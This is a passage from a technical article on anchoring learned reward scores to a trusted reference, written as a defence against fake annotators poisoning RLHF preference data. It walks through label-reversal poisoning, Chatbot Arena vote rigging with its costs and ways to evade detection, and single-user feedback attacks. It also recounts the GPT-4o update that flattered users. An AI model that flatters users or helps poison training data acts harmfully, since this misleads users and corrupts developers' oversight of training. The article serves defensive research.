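# Anchoring learned rewards to a trusted reference as a defence against fake annotators

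## Reward models, fake annotators and trusted references

A reward model is a function that scores an AI system's answers. Developers fit it to comparisons, which are recorded judgements that one answer is better than another, and then use the scores to train a second model. Anyone who controls many of the accounts that supply the comparisons can therefore distort the scores and, through them, the second model's behaviour. One defence is to add a penalty during fitting that pulls the learned scores toward a reference the developer trusts. The penalty affects honest and fake comparisons alike, so when honest raters disagree with the reference, the scores reflect their judgements less closely.

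### From comparisons to a trained model

Researchers call the technique reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. First, a developer starts with a language model that can already follow requests. Next, people compare answers, and the developer fits a reward model to their choices. Finally, the language model, now called the "policy", writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

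The method predates ChatGPT, which made it widely known. For *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched pairs of short clips from simulated environments and marked the one they preferred. OpenAI later applied the same idea to written instructions in InstructGPT, the subject of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The company hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 comparisons, so each task yielded between 6 and 36. The final training step used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. This gives an attacker leverage, because the data used to train the reward model determines the scores of answers that no rater read.

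The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the model puts the probability that a rater prefers A at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \text{logistic}(r_A - r_B), \qquad \text{logistic}(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding the same number to every score changes nothing. A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means about 73% of raters should prefer A, and a gap of 3 means about 95% should. Elo ratings in chess work the same way.

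For each comparison, the training loss is $-\log \text{logistic}(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. It is close to zero when the answer the rater chose has a much higher score, and it grows roughly in proportion to the gap when the rejected answer has a much higher score. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the average of this loss.

One pair of answers is enough to see what the procedure computes. Suppose a share $p$ of all comparisons between A and B favours A, and write $d$ for the gap $r_A - r_B$. The average loss is

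$$-p\log \text{logistic}(d) - (1-p)\log\bigl(1-\text{logistic}(d)\bigr),$$

and its slope in $d$ is $\text{logistic}(d) - p$. The slope vanishes where $\text{logistic}(d) = p$. So the fitted model predicts that A wins with exactly the frequency with which A won in the data: the unpenalised fit is a count of votes, written on a different scale.

With more than two answers, the match holds for averages. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that when every pair of answers has equal weight, each answer's average win rate in the data equals its average win rate under the fitted scores plus a term proportional to the penalty. With no penalty, the two averages are equal. The Borda count ranks options by such averages, and An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, accordingly treat reward-model training as an election that developers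 hold without calling it one.

If every rater prefers A, then $p = 1$ and no finite gap satisfies the equation; the loss keeps falling as $d$ grows. Procaccia and colleagues therefore include a small penalty on large scores to guarantee that a solution exists, so a pull toward some fixed point was part of the standard formula before anyone thought of it as a defence. The vote-share result is exact for a table that stores a separate score for each answer, but only a rough guide for a neural reward model. The network computes scores from the text, so a label on one pair also shifts the scores of similar answers.

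### Fake accounts

Suppose there are 800 honest comparisons between A and B, and 320 favour A. The pooled share is 40% and the fitted gap is −0.41, so B has the higher score. Someone then opens enough extra accounts to submit 200 more comparisons, all for A. The pooled share rises to 52% (520 out of 1,000) and the gap to +0.08, so A now has the higher score, even though 60% of the honest comparisons favoured B.

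Security researchers call this a sybil attack, a term from work on peer-to-peer networks. *The Sybil Attack*, by Douceur, defined it as one participant forging multiple identities. By extension, a sybil is a fake or duplicate account run by someone who already controls others. Douceur argued that without a central authority to vouch for identities, the attack is always possible except under assumptions that no large system meets, such as near-equal resources for every participant and simultaneous checks on all of them. He also showed that if each dishonest participant can present $g$ identities, a system that tolerates a share $\varphi$ of bad identities tolerates only a share $\varphi/g$ of bad participants. For example, a rating scheme that withstands up to 30% hostile accounts withstands only up to 3% hostile people if each of them can run ten accounts.

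How easy this is depends on where the comparisons come from. A developer who hires 40 screened contractors through a vendor has the kind of authority Douceur had in mind, provided the vendor checks who is behind each account. Much feedback is collected without such an authority. Lambert describes chat applications that show ordinary users two answers and ask which is better, or attach thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to each reply. Some companies train on these clicks, while others use them only for evaluation. Lambert also counts data collection among the most opaque parts of the pipeline, so outsiders have little evidence for judging how exposed a given model is.

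An attacker's power depends on how they label the pairs they are given, whether they can choose the pairs, and how many accounts they control. These factors are easy to confuse.

*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies attackers who control labels. The developer chooses the pairs to be compared, and the attacker can reverse at most B of the recorded preferences. Wu and colleagues list several ways to do this, including signing up as an annotator on a crowdwork site, bribing annotators who already work there, and planting malware that submits answers from a user's device. The attacker aims to raise or lower the scores of chosen outcomes, such as harmful replies or a competitor's product, while keeping the reward model's overall accuracy high enough to avoid scrutiny.

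Reversing a label has more effect than adding one, because it takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. In the example above, A overtakes B after 81 reversals among the 800 honest comparisons, or after 161 additions. In a larger dataset, the attacker can also choose the labels that most affect the target. Wu and colleagues did this and reached full success in their most extreme case with 0.3% of the data. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that the effect of any one label is harder to predict than in other kinds of data tampering, because preference labels are discrete and affect the policy only indirectly.

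An attacker who controls the pairs decides what gets compared. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), the attacker injects pairs into the preference data, which is a realistic worry for anyone who trains on public datasets. Such an attacker can write a preferred answer that praises some company or person and pair it with one that does not. Relabelling could not achieve this if the developer's own pairs never covered the subject. Developers often generate the answers from the model they are training, because comparisons on its own output work better. This also prevents an attacker from writing the answers, but the attacker may still be able to supply prompts. Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from customers who used a test interface, so people who never labelled anything had some say in which questions the contractors saw.

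The number of accounts matters because most limits apply per account. OpenAI took at most 200 prompts from any one user ID for InstructGPT. Under a rule like that, someone with ten accounts can contribute ten times as much as someone with one. Extra accounts also make fake opinions look like independent agreement.

All of this concerns duplicate annotators, but the "clones" in clone-robust alignment are duplicate answers. These near-copies of one reply distort the learned scores even when every rater is honest.

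### No answer key

In many kinds of crowdwork, a manager can catch cheats by mixing in questions with known answers. Preferences offer little to check against. Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, which a rater can judge on quality but not on correctness. Even on factual questions, the answer a rater chose is often just the better of two flawed ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that manual screening cannot reliably find poisoned comparisons, because a hostile label may look exactly like an unusual but sincere preference.

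Honest annotators disagree often enough that a fake one can be hard to detect. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that InstructGPT's contractors, who had passed a screening test and worked from detailed instructions, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In an earlier project on summaries, researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Suppose a hostile account labels like an honest contractor but reverses its choice on one comparison in twenty. If those comparisons are typical, its agreement with its peers drops from 72.6% to about 70.3%. Over 400 comparisons, chance alone moves an honest contractor's rate by about 2.2 points either way, so a drop of this size isn't enough evidence to dismiss the account.

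A developer might instead look for accounts that agree with each other suspiciously often, which will expose clumsy attackers. But people who share a religion, a profession or a political outlook also agree with each other more than with everyone else, so a filter strict enough to remove a careful group of sybils will tend to remove some sincere minorities too. An and Du list resistance to strategic annotators among the field's open problems. In their view, solving it requires changing incentives, sampling and the rule for combining votes together, rather than relying on filtering alone.

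### The reference and the strength of the pull

A developer who cannot tell honest votes from fake ones can still limit how far the votes move the result. To do this, the developer needs a reference, which is a reward, score, policy or status quo that they trust before counting the comparisons in question. The reference might be a reward model fitted to a few thousand judgements by the developer's own staff, or a neutral score of zero for everything. When the reference is a reward, θ0 denotes it.

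Training then minimises the average loss per comparison plus a penalty that grows as the fit moves away from the reference. The weight on that penalty is the anchor strength, λ. At λ = 0, the fit reproduces the pooled vote share, including the fake votes. As λ grows without limit, the fit approaches the reference, whatever the votes. In between, the fit settles where a further small step toward the votes would increase the penalty by as much as it reduces the loss. For a quadratic penalty, this balance gives an explicit bound on an attacker's influence.

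λ is set against the average loss rather than the sum. Against the sum, a fixed penalty would become relatively weaker as comparisons accumulated, and an attacker with enough accounts could overwhelm it by volume. Against the average, the penalty resists 1,000 fake comparisons in a set of 10,000 as strongly as 10,000 in a set of 100,000. The attacker's influence therefore depends on the sybil share, ε, which is the fraction of comparisons the attacker controls (or of voting weight, where votes carry different weights). This can differ widely from the fraction of people or accounts, since one busy account may submit more comparisons than fifty rarely used ones.

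RLHF pipelines have long used a related anchor at a later stage. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a penalty that keeps the policy from moving too far from the original language model, and InstructGPT used a similar one to stop the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model. In both cases the reference is a policy, and the penalty applies only after the reward model is finished. If fake accounts have already corrupted the reward model's scores, the penalty limits how far the policy shifts in response but doesn't correct the scores.

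Two questions apply to any anchored system, whether it trains a language model, counts votes or ranks videos: how far can a hostile minority with share ε move the result, and how far can an honest majority that disagrees with the reference move it? The 1,000 comparisons from earlier show why the two must be answered together. The 520 votes for A might be 320 honest votes and 200 fakes, or 520 honest votes from a crowd with no fakes. A rule that uses only the totals and a reference must return the same scores in both cases, so if its pull toward B is strong enough to defeat the fakes, it also overrules the honest majority.

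## Attacks on ordinary preference training and its penalty toward a reference policy

With two answers and a 60–40 honest majority, an attacker needed to control close to a fifth of all comparisons to reverse the result. Neural reward models can be far easier to attack, because an attacker can focus on the few comparisons that matter for one answer.

### Reversed labels in a reward model's data

Wu and colleagues attacked a language-model reward model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF-30k, a public set of about 30,000 pairs of answers labelled for which is less harmful. They tried to promote the answer that a reward model trained on clean data scored lowest, the hardest target, by reversing labels on comparisons whose answers resembled it. The attack counted as successful when the target outscored the other answers in the data. Reversing 0.3% of the labels, about 90 if training used the full set, was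 enough for a 100% success rate. The opposite attack, pushing the best answer down, worked equally well. Accuracy on held-out comparisons barely fell in either case. Wu and colleagues ran the experiment only once because it took so much computing, so the success rate has no error bar.

They attribute the result to the dataset, which covers a limited range of prompts and answers. Many comparisons contain near-copies of the target, and reversing just those is enough for the attack to work. So 0.3% of the dataset can be a large share of the comparisons relevant to one answer, and a sybil share ε measured over the whole dataset understates what a targeted attacker can do.

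Results varied considerably in other settings. On Amazon product ratings, the best attack on a neural reward model succeeded 60–70% of the time with 1% of labels reversed and every time with 5%. A linear reward model on the same data resisted attack until 10% of labels were reversed. With 10% reversed, attacks succeeded about 90% of the time on a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper and just over 50% of the time on two other simulated robots.

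The poisoning also affected the policy. Wu and colleagues picked a target answer that the language model gave less than 1% of the time, then trained the model with poisoned reward models. It gave the target answer 93% of the time when they had reversed 1% of the labels, and 99% of the time when they had reversed 5%.

The experiments also tested four defences from other areas of machine learning. Two, spectral outlier detection and Meta-Sift, look for anomalous data and remove it before training. Another trains a model, discards the comparisons that fit it worst, and trains again. ALIBI randomises labels and then corrects for the noise statistically. Meta-Sift was too slow for the language-model data, and the other three made no real difference there, even when only 0.3% of labels were reversed. A likely reason is that the reversed labels all agree with one another, so a model trained on them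 fits them well and they don't look anomalous. ALIBI did best on the other data. On the product ratings with 10% of labels reversed, it cut the attack's success rate from 100% to about 60% for promotion and 40% for demotion. None of the four defences pulls scores toward a trusted reference, so these experiments don't show how the attack would fare against an anchored reward model.

Wu and colleagues also point out that few people label such data. Their dataset comes from a collection of roughly 330,000 question-answer pairs from 70 annotators, so four hostile annotators could corrupt nearly 6% of the collection. They recommend using many annotators who each label a little, and taking the majority of several votes on each comparison. This is good advice against four corrupt annotators, but it does much less against one person with many accounts, and recruiting hundreds of annotators from an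 open website could make it easier for those accounts to get in unnoticed.

### Rigged rankings

Chatbot Arena is a public website where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. The site fits Bradley–Terry scores to all the votes and publishes a leaderboard. This is the same fitting procedure used for reward models, except that it scores models rather than answers. Two studies from 2025 simulated attacks on a copy of about 1.7 million real votes.

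*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes an attacker who works out which model wrote each answer and votes for a chosen model whenever it appears. Simple text classifiers could recognise a target model with more than 95% accuracy. Each of the eight possible one-place moves within the top five took between 163 and 3,125 votes, and six took fewer than 1,000. Lifting the last of 129 models by four places took 381. The attacker needed far more prompts than votes, because any one model appears in only a small fraction of match-ups. The one-place moves within the top five required between 10,000 and 196,000 prompts.

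Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that an attacker doesn't have to wait for the target model to appear. Bradley–Terry scores depend on one another, so every match-up is useful to the attacker. If the target has mostly faced model D, a fake win for D over some third model raises D's score, and the fit raises the target's score too because its record against D hasn't changed. With 20,000 rigged votes, about 1.3% of the total, targets rose by roughly ten places, compared with about four when the attacker voted only on match-ups that included the target. Targets rose by five or six places even when they never appeared in the rigged match-ups. Another 100,000 honest votes arriving at the same time reduced the gain by about one place. According to the abstract, "only hundreds of new votes" can improve rankings, but the ten-place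 gain took 20,000.

A vote between two answers can thus change the score of a third, even when the scores are stored in a table and no neural network spreads the effect.

The main defences work by making the attack expensive. Suppose the attacker needs $N$ actions, each account can perform at most $m$ before it looks suspicious, and an account, an action and the classifier each have a price. Then

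$$\text{cost} = \lceil N/m \rceil \, c_{\text{account}} + N \, c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{classifier}}.$$

With no protection, an attacker needs only one account, and the attack costs little more than the $440 needed to train the classifier. Requiring logins tied to a phone number or social media profile makes each account more expensive. Rate limits lower $m$, so the attacker needs more accounts. CAPTCHAs raise the cost of each action. Refusing repeated prompts adds about $2.20 per action because the attacker must train a new classifier each time, so an attack that needs 10,000 prompts would cost $22,000. When the study appeared, Chatbot Arena already had bot protection and rate limits and was adding logins, and its developers knew of no real attempts at manipulation.

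Statistical detection is less reliable. A site can flag accounts whose votes differ from the usual pattern, but an attacker can avoid being flagged by following the public ranking in every match-up that doesn't matter to the attack. The site could publish a slightly wrong leaderboard to expose attackers who copy it, but everyone else would also see the less accurate rankings.

Min and colleagues tested a filter that comes close to anchoring. It uses the historical scores as its reference and discards any vote for a model that is a clear underdog according to those scores. At the strictest setting, where the favourite's predicted chance of winning exceeds 70%, their best attacks still gained six or seven places. The filter also discards honest votes. If one model truly wins 75% of the time against another, the filter removes every vote for the weaker model, a quarter of the honest total, and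 leaves the favourite with a 100% win rate.

### The KL penalty

RLHF still "typically includes" the penalty that keeps the policy near the original language model, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The penalty's exact form shows how much protection it gives.

Write $\pi(y)$ for the probability that the policy gives answer $y$ to some prompt, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for the reference policy's probability. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ over the answers the policy gives. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. Training looks for the policy that maximises

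$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r$ is the learned reward and $\beta$ is the weight on the penalty. It plays the same part for the policy as the anchor strength λ plays for a reward.

This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use as their starting point:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

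Here $Z$ just makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the optimum, take logarithms and rearrange to get $r(y) = \beta\log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)) + \beta\log Z$. Put that into the objective. The $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ terms cancel, and what remains is

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The policy has no effect on the first term. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$.

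The trained policy is the reference policy with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. The smaller β is, the stronger the scaling. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that as β approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-reward answers among those the reference could give.

Now suppose an attack changes the reward of every answer by at most δ, in either direction. The factor $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$ then changes by at most $\exp(\delta/\beta)$. $Z$ is a weighted average of such factors, so it changes by at most $\exp(\delta/\beta)$ too. In the worst case the two changes work in the same direction, and each answer's probability rises or falls by a factor of at most

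$$\exp\!\left(\frac{2\delta}{\beta}\right).$$

For δ = 0.2 and β = 0.1 this is $e^4$, or about 55. An attacker gets close to the limit by raising the reward of one rare answer and lowering the rewards of all the others. This raises the rare answer's probability from 0.1% to about 5%, or from 1% to about 36%. For very small shifts, a proof in *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the slope of an answer's probability with respect to its own reward, which works out to $\pi(y)(1-\pi(y))/\beta$. Answers with probabilities near 50% are therefore the easiest to move in percentage points.

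In the 1,000 comparisons between A and B, the honest votes gave a reward gap of −0.41, and 200 fake votes moved it to +0.08. If the reference policy gives A and B equally often and never anything else, the share of A in the trained policy's answers depends on β as follows.

| β | Honest votes only | With the fake votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 69% |
| 1 | 40% | 52% |
| 10 | 49.0% | 50.2% |

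At β = 1 the policy reproduces the vote shares exactly. Below β = 1 it exaggerates the majority's lead, so a modest number of fake votes makes the policy usually give an answer it almost never gave before. At β = 10 both fake and honest votes have little effect, and a 60–40 majority for B barely shifts the policy from an even split.

In every row of the right-hand column, the reward model still ranks A above B, because the KL penalty constrains only the policy. If the developer later uses the same reward model to train another policy with a smaller β, the fake votes will influence that policy more, without any further action by the attacker. Reducing δ itself requires a penalty on the reward scores, such as a quadratic penalty for moving away from a trusted reward.

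The bound also needs δ to cover every answer the policy might give, including those no rater saw. Ordinary reward-model training does not guarantee this. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that without such a limit, the penalty can fail badly when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are not especially rare. Some policies then earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference in KL divergence, yet are no more useful than the reference. Such a policy occasionally gives a wildly overrated answer, often enough to raise the average reward but too rarely to incur much of a penalty.

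Relaxing the penalty produces better answers when errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality. The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked mostly light-tailed. This offers limited reassurance against sybils, because an attacker chooses which answers to overrate and can break the assumption that errors are unrelated to quality by choosing bad ones. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward function would rule out the catastrophic case, which is another reason to limit the scores.

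Some developers also replace the reference partway through training with the current policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that if the policy reaches the optimum each time and the reward stays the same, $k$ rounds multiply the original reference by $\exp(kr/\beta)$, just as a single round with penalty $\beta/k$ would. The bound on an attacker becomes $\exp(2k\delta/\beta)$, so the factor of 55 grows to about 163,000 after three rounds. The equivalence is imperfect in practice, as resetting the reference gave clearly better true rewards than lowering β in the paper's experiments. Still, a developer who resets the reference has a weaker anchor than β suggests.

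### Direct preference optimisation

Many developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy on the comparisons themselves. Rafailov and colleagues made this possible with direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which reads the formula for the optimal policy backwards. The reward of an answer is $\beta \log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ plus a term, $\beta\log Z$, that is the same for every answer to the prompt. That term cancels when one score is subtracted from another, and the loss for one comparison becomes

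$$-\log \text{logistic}\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}})} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}})}\right).$$

An answer's reward is now a measure of how much more likely the policy makes it than the reference did. This looks like an anchored reward, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in the loss. The anchor does very little against fake votes, however. Take one pair again, with a share $p$ of the votes for A. The average loss is lowest where the logistic function of the reward gap equals $p$, exactly as it was for an ordinary reward model. Solving for the policy gives

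$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The two-stage method produces the same odds from an unpenalised reward model. With 520 votes out of 1,000 and β = 0.1, A again ends up with 69%. With the fake votes included, the implied reward gap is +0.08 at every value of β. DPO measures reward from a zero point set by the reference, but its loss has no separate penalty for moving away from zero.

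Rafailov and colleagues proved more generally that, under mild assumptions, the DPO form can represent every reward that fits the Bradley–Terry model, apart from differences that affect neither the comparisons nor the best policy. They present this as a strength because the form can represent whatever honest raters want, but it can also represent whatever an attacker wants.

DPO does worse than a two-stage pipeline when the votes on a pair are unanimous, which happens often because datasets commonly have very few votes per pair, as Wu and colleagues observe. Unanimous votes give $p = 1$, for which the formula has no finite solution at any β, and the loss keeps falling as the policy's probability of the rejected answer approaches zero. A two-stage pipeline whose reward model has finite scores would stop short of that extreme. Real DPO runs end long before it, but how far they go depends on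 when the developer stops training, so nobody can state a bound in advance. The DPO update also gives most weight to comparisons that the current policy gets wrong, which amplifies both honest corrections and false labels that contradict what the model had learned.

### One user's votes

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of training against a very weak attacker, one ordinary user who can write prompts and vote on the replies but can't write the replies or touch the training data. Most of the experiments used KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Like DPO, KTO measures rewards against a reference policy, so these experiments all included an anchor.

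The attacker prompted the model to give sometimes an accurate reply and sometimes a false or harmful one, then rewarded the false or harmful replies. Hillel and colleagues simulated this feedback and mixed 200 hostile examples with 1,800 ordinary ones from a public dataset. They trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on the mixture and tested it without the attacker's prompts. In multiple-choice tests about an invented animal, the model picked the false claim 5% of the time before this training and 51% or 65% of the time afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine check of the model's abilities would have missed the attack.

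One person could realistically contribute two hundred examples. A cap on votes as high as InstructGPT's cap on prompts would have allowed the whole attack.

The effects were much weaker when the model had to write its own answer, although it still produced the insecure code the attacker wanted in 60% of open-ended programming tasks. The false facts mostly did not appear. In a preliminary run where 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were hostile, they appeared in only 16% of answers. With DPO in place of KTO, Hillel and colleagues report effects of 11% in multiple-choice tests and 5% in open-ended ones. They call this comparable to KTO, which overstates the similarity. The evidence that one user can change a model for everyone comes mainly from the insecure code and the multiple-choice tests, and the models tested were small, open ones without whatever safeguards commercial systems have.

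Their finding about dilution matters more for anchoring. The attack's success depended much more on the number of hostile examples than on their share of the data. With 100 hostile examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suspect that ordinary feedback doesn't cancel the attack because it is about other things. Hostile votes made up 1% of the total but probably all or nearly all of the votes on that piece of news.

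If the penalty applied to the reward and were weighed against the average loss, extra honest votes on any subject would dilute the attack, and the score for the false news would move back toward the reference as the dataset grew. Sincere votes on rarely raised subjects would lose influence in the same way.

### A trusted signal outweighed

User votes changed a widely used model in April 2025 without any involvement from sybils. On 25 April, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day.

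OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the result. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ChatGPT users and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI also noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. An earlier post that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback.

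Neither post mentions attackers or fake accounts. As far as anyone has reported, the votes came from real people who liked what they read, so checking identities would have made no difference. The mechanism still resembles a weakened anchor, because adding a new signal to a mixture reduces the trusted signal's share of the total unless the developer raises the trusted signal's weight. The posts don't give the weights, so outsiders can't tell how large the shift was.

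The tests before launch had a similar weakness. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and judged it partly by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, so it used the same kind of approval both to train the model and to check that the training had worked. The company's offline evaluations also looked good, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well, and later called that the wrong decision. It has since promised to block launches over such problems even when the user tests look good.

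## Bradley–Terry scores with a quadratic penalty toward a reference

A KL penalty on the policy leaves corrupted reward scores unchanged, but a penalty on the scores themselves can stop fake votes from moving them far. The simplest version penalises the squared distance between the learned scores and the reference. A short derivation shows that this penalty puts a firm limit on how far any attacker can move the scores, and a similar limit on how far honest raters can.

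### Two limits

Write θ for the full list of scores, θ0 for the reference's scores for the same answers, and ‖θ − θ0‖ for the straight-line distance between the two lists. With $n$ comparisons, training minimises

$$F(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the Bradley–Terry loss on comparison $i$.

The proof needs two facts about this loss. The first is that its slope is limited. If a rater chose A over B, raising A's score reduces the loss at a rate of $1 - \text{logistic}(r_A - r_B)$, which never exceeds 1, and lowering B's score reduces it at the same rate. The gradient lists these slopes for all the scores and has only two non-zero entries here, so its length is at most √2, however absurd the comparison is. We call this bound $G$.

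The second fact is that the loss is convex: along any straight line, its slope never falls. The penalty adds a curvature of λ in every direction, so $F$ curves upward at a rate of at least λ everywhere. Mathematicians call this strong convexity. It means that for any two lists of scores $u$ and $v$,

$$(\nabla F(u) - \nabla F(v))\cdot(u-v) \;\ge\; \lambda\,\|u-v\|^2.$$

Now suppose sybils supply a share ε of the comparisons. If $L_H$ is the average loss on the honest comparisons and $L_S$ the average loss on the fake ones, the pooled average is $(1-\varepsilon)L_H + \varepsilon L_S$. Let $\theta_H$ minimise $F_H$, the honest loss plus the penalty, and let $\theta_P$ minimise $F_P$, the pooled loss plus the penalty. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so $\nabla F_P(\theta_P) = 0$ and

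$$\nabla F_H(\theta_P) = \nabla F_H(\theta_P) - \nabla F_P(\theta_P) = \varepsilon\,\bigl(\nabla L_H(\theta_P) - \nabla L_S(\theta_P)\bigr).$$

The penalty terms cancel. Each gradient on the right is an average of gradients no longer than $G$, so the whole right-hand side is no longer than $2\varepsilon G$. Put $u = \theta_P$ and $v = \theta_H$ into the strong convexity inequality for $F_H$, and use $\nabla F_H(\theta_H) = 0$:

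$$\lambda\,\|\theta_P-\theta_H\|^2 \;\le\; \nabla F_H(\theta_P)\cdot(\theta_P-\theta_H) \;\le\; 2\varepsilon G\,\|\theta_P-\theta_H\|.$$

Dividing both ends by $\lambda\|\theta_P-\theta_H\|$ gives the limit on the sybils:

$$\|\theta_P-\theta_H\| \;\le\; \frac{2\varepsilon G}{\lambda}.$$

The same limit also holds for an attacker who reverses a share ε of existing labels instead of adding new ones, but it can be halved, because reversing a Bradley–Terry label changes its gradient by exactly √2, which is $G$ rather than $2G$.

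The second limit takes one line. At the minimum of $F$ the pull of the penalty balances the pull of the data, so $\lambda(\theta-\theta_0)$ equals minus the gradient of the average loss. That gradient is no longer than $G$, and therefore

$$\|\theta-\theta_0\| \;\le\; \frac{G}{\lambda}.$$

No set of comparisons can take the scores further from the reference than this, even if every rater agrees on every pair.

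Doubling λ halves both limits, so their ratio is 2ε whatever λ is. If sybils hold a tenth of the comparisons, the limit on them is a fifth of the limit on everyone together. Neither limit depends on how good the reference is. The first caps how far sybils can move the scores from where honest raters would have put them *under the same penalty*, and those scores may themselves be far from what the honest raters think.

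Privacy researchers used this argument before fake annotators were a concern. They need to know how far one person's record can move a fitted model to work out how much random noise will hide the record. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (2009) proves that, when the inputs have length at most 1 and the slope of the loss never exceeds 1, changing one of $n$ records moves the solution by at most $2/(n\Lambda)$, where $\Lambda$ is the weight on the penalty. *Differentially Private Generalized Linear Models Revisited* (2022) treats the version for larger inputs and steeper losses as standard. With $\varepsilon n$ fake records instead of one, $n$ cancels and the bound becomes $2\varepsilon G/\lambda$. The 2009 proof works for any differentiable penalty with enough curvature, including one centred on a trusted reference.

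That proof covers linear predictors, which include a table of scores. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) writes each comparison as a row with +1 for one competitor, −1 for the other and 0 elsewhere, which turns the Bradley–Terry model into ordinary logistic regression. At λ = 0 the formula sets no limit, and dropping a handful of preferences can change the top rankings, as the paper's title says.

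The first limit supplies the cap δ that the KL analysis needed on how far an attack shifts any answer's reward. With δ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, an attack could still multiply an answer's probability by 55. To guarantee δ = 0.2 against sybils with 10% of the comparisons, a developer using a score table needs λ = 2 × 0.1 × √2 / 0.2, or about 1.41. This is a very strong anchor. Suppose the reference rates A and B equally, all the comparisons are between A and B, and every rater picks A. The fitted gap is then only 0.53, so the model predicts that 63% of raters prefer A.

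### One pair of answers

With two answers, θ can stand for the gap $r_A - r_B$ itself. Setting the slope of the penalised loss to zero gives

$$\text{logistic}(\theta) - p + \lambda(\theta-\theta_0) = 0,$$

where $p$ is the share of all comparisons that favour A. In this form $G$ is 1. (Penalising the two scores separately acts on the gap only half as strongly, so values of λ are not comparable between the two set-ups.) The figures below are worked examples from solving this equation numerically; no published experiment produced them.

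Suppose honest raters favour A over B by 70 to 30, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.847. In the first case, sybils cast 30% of all comparisons, every one for B, so $p$ = 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the reference gap is correct at +0.847. In the second case, there are no sybils, but the reference gap has the wrong sign, at −0.847.

| λ | Gap with 30% sybils and a correct reference | Gap with no sybils and a wrong reference |
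|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.04 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| 0.236 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.67 | −0.52 |

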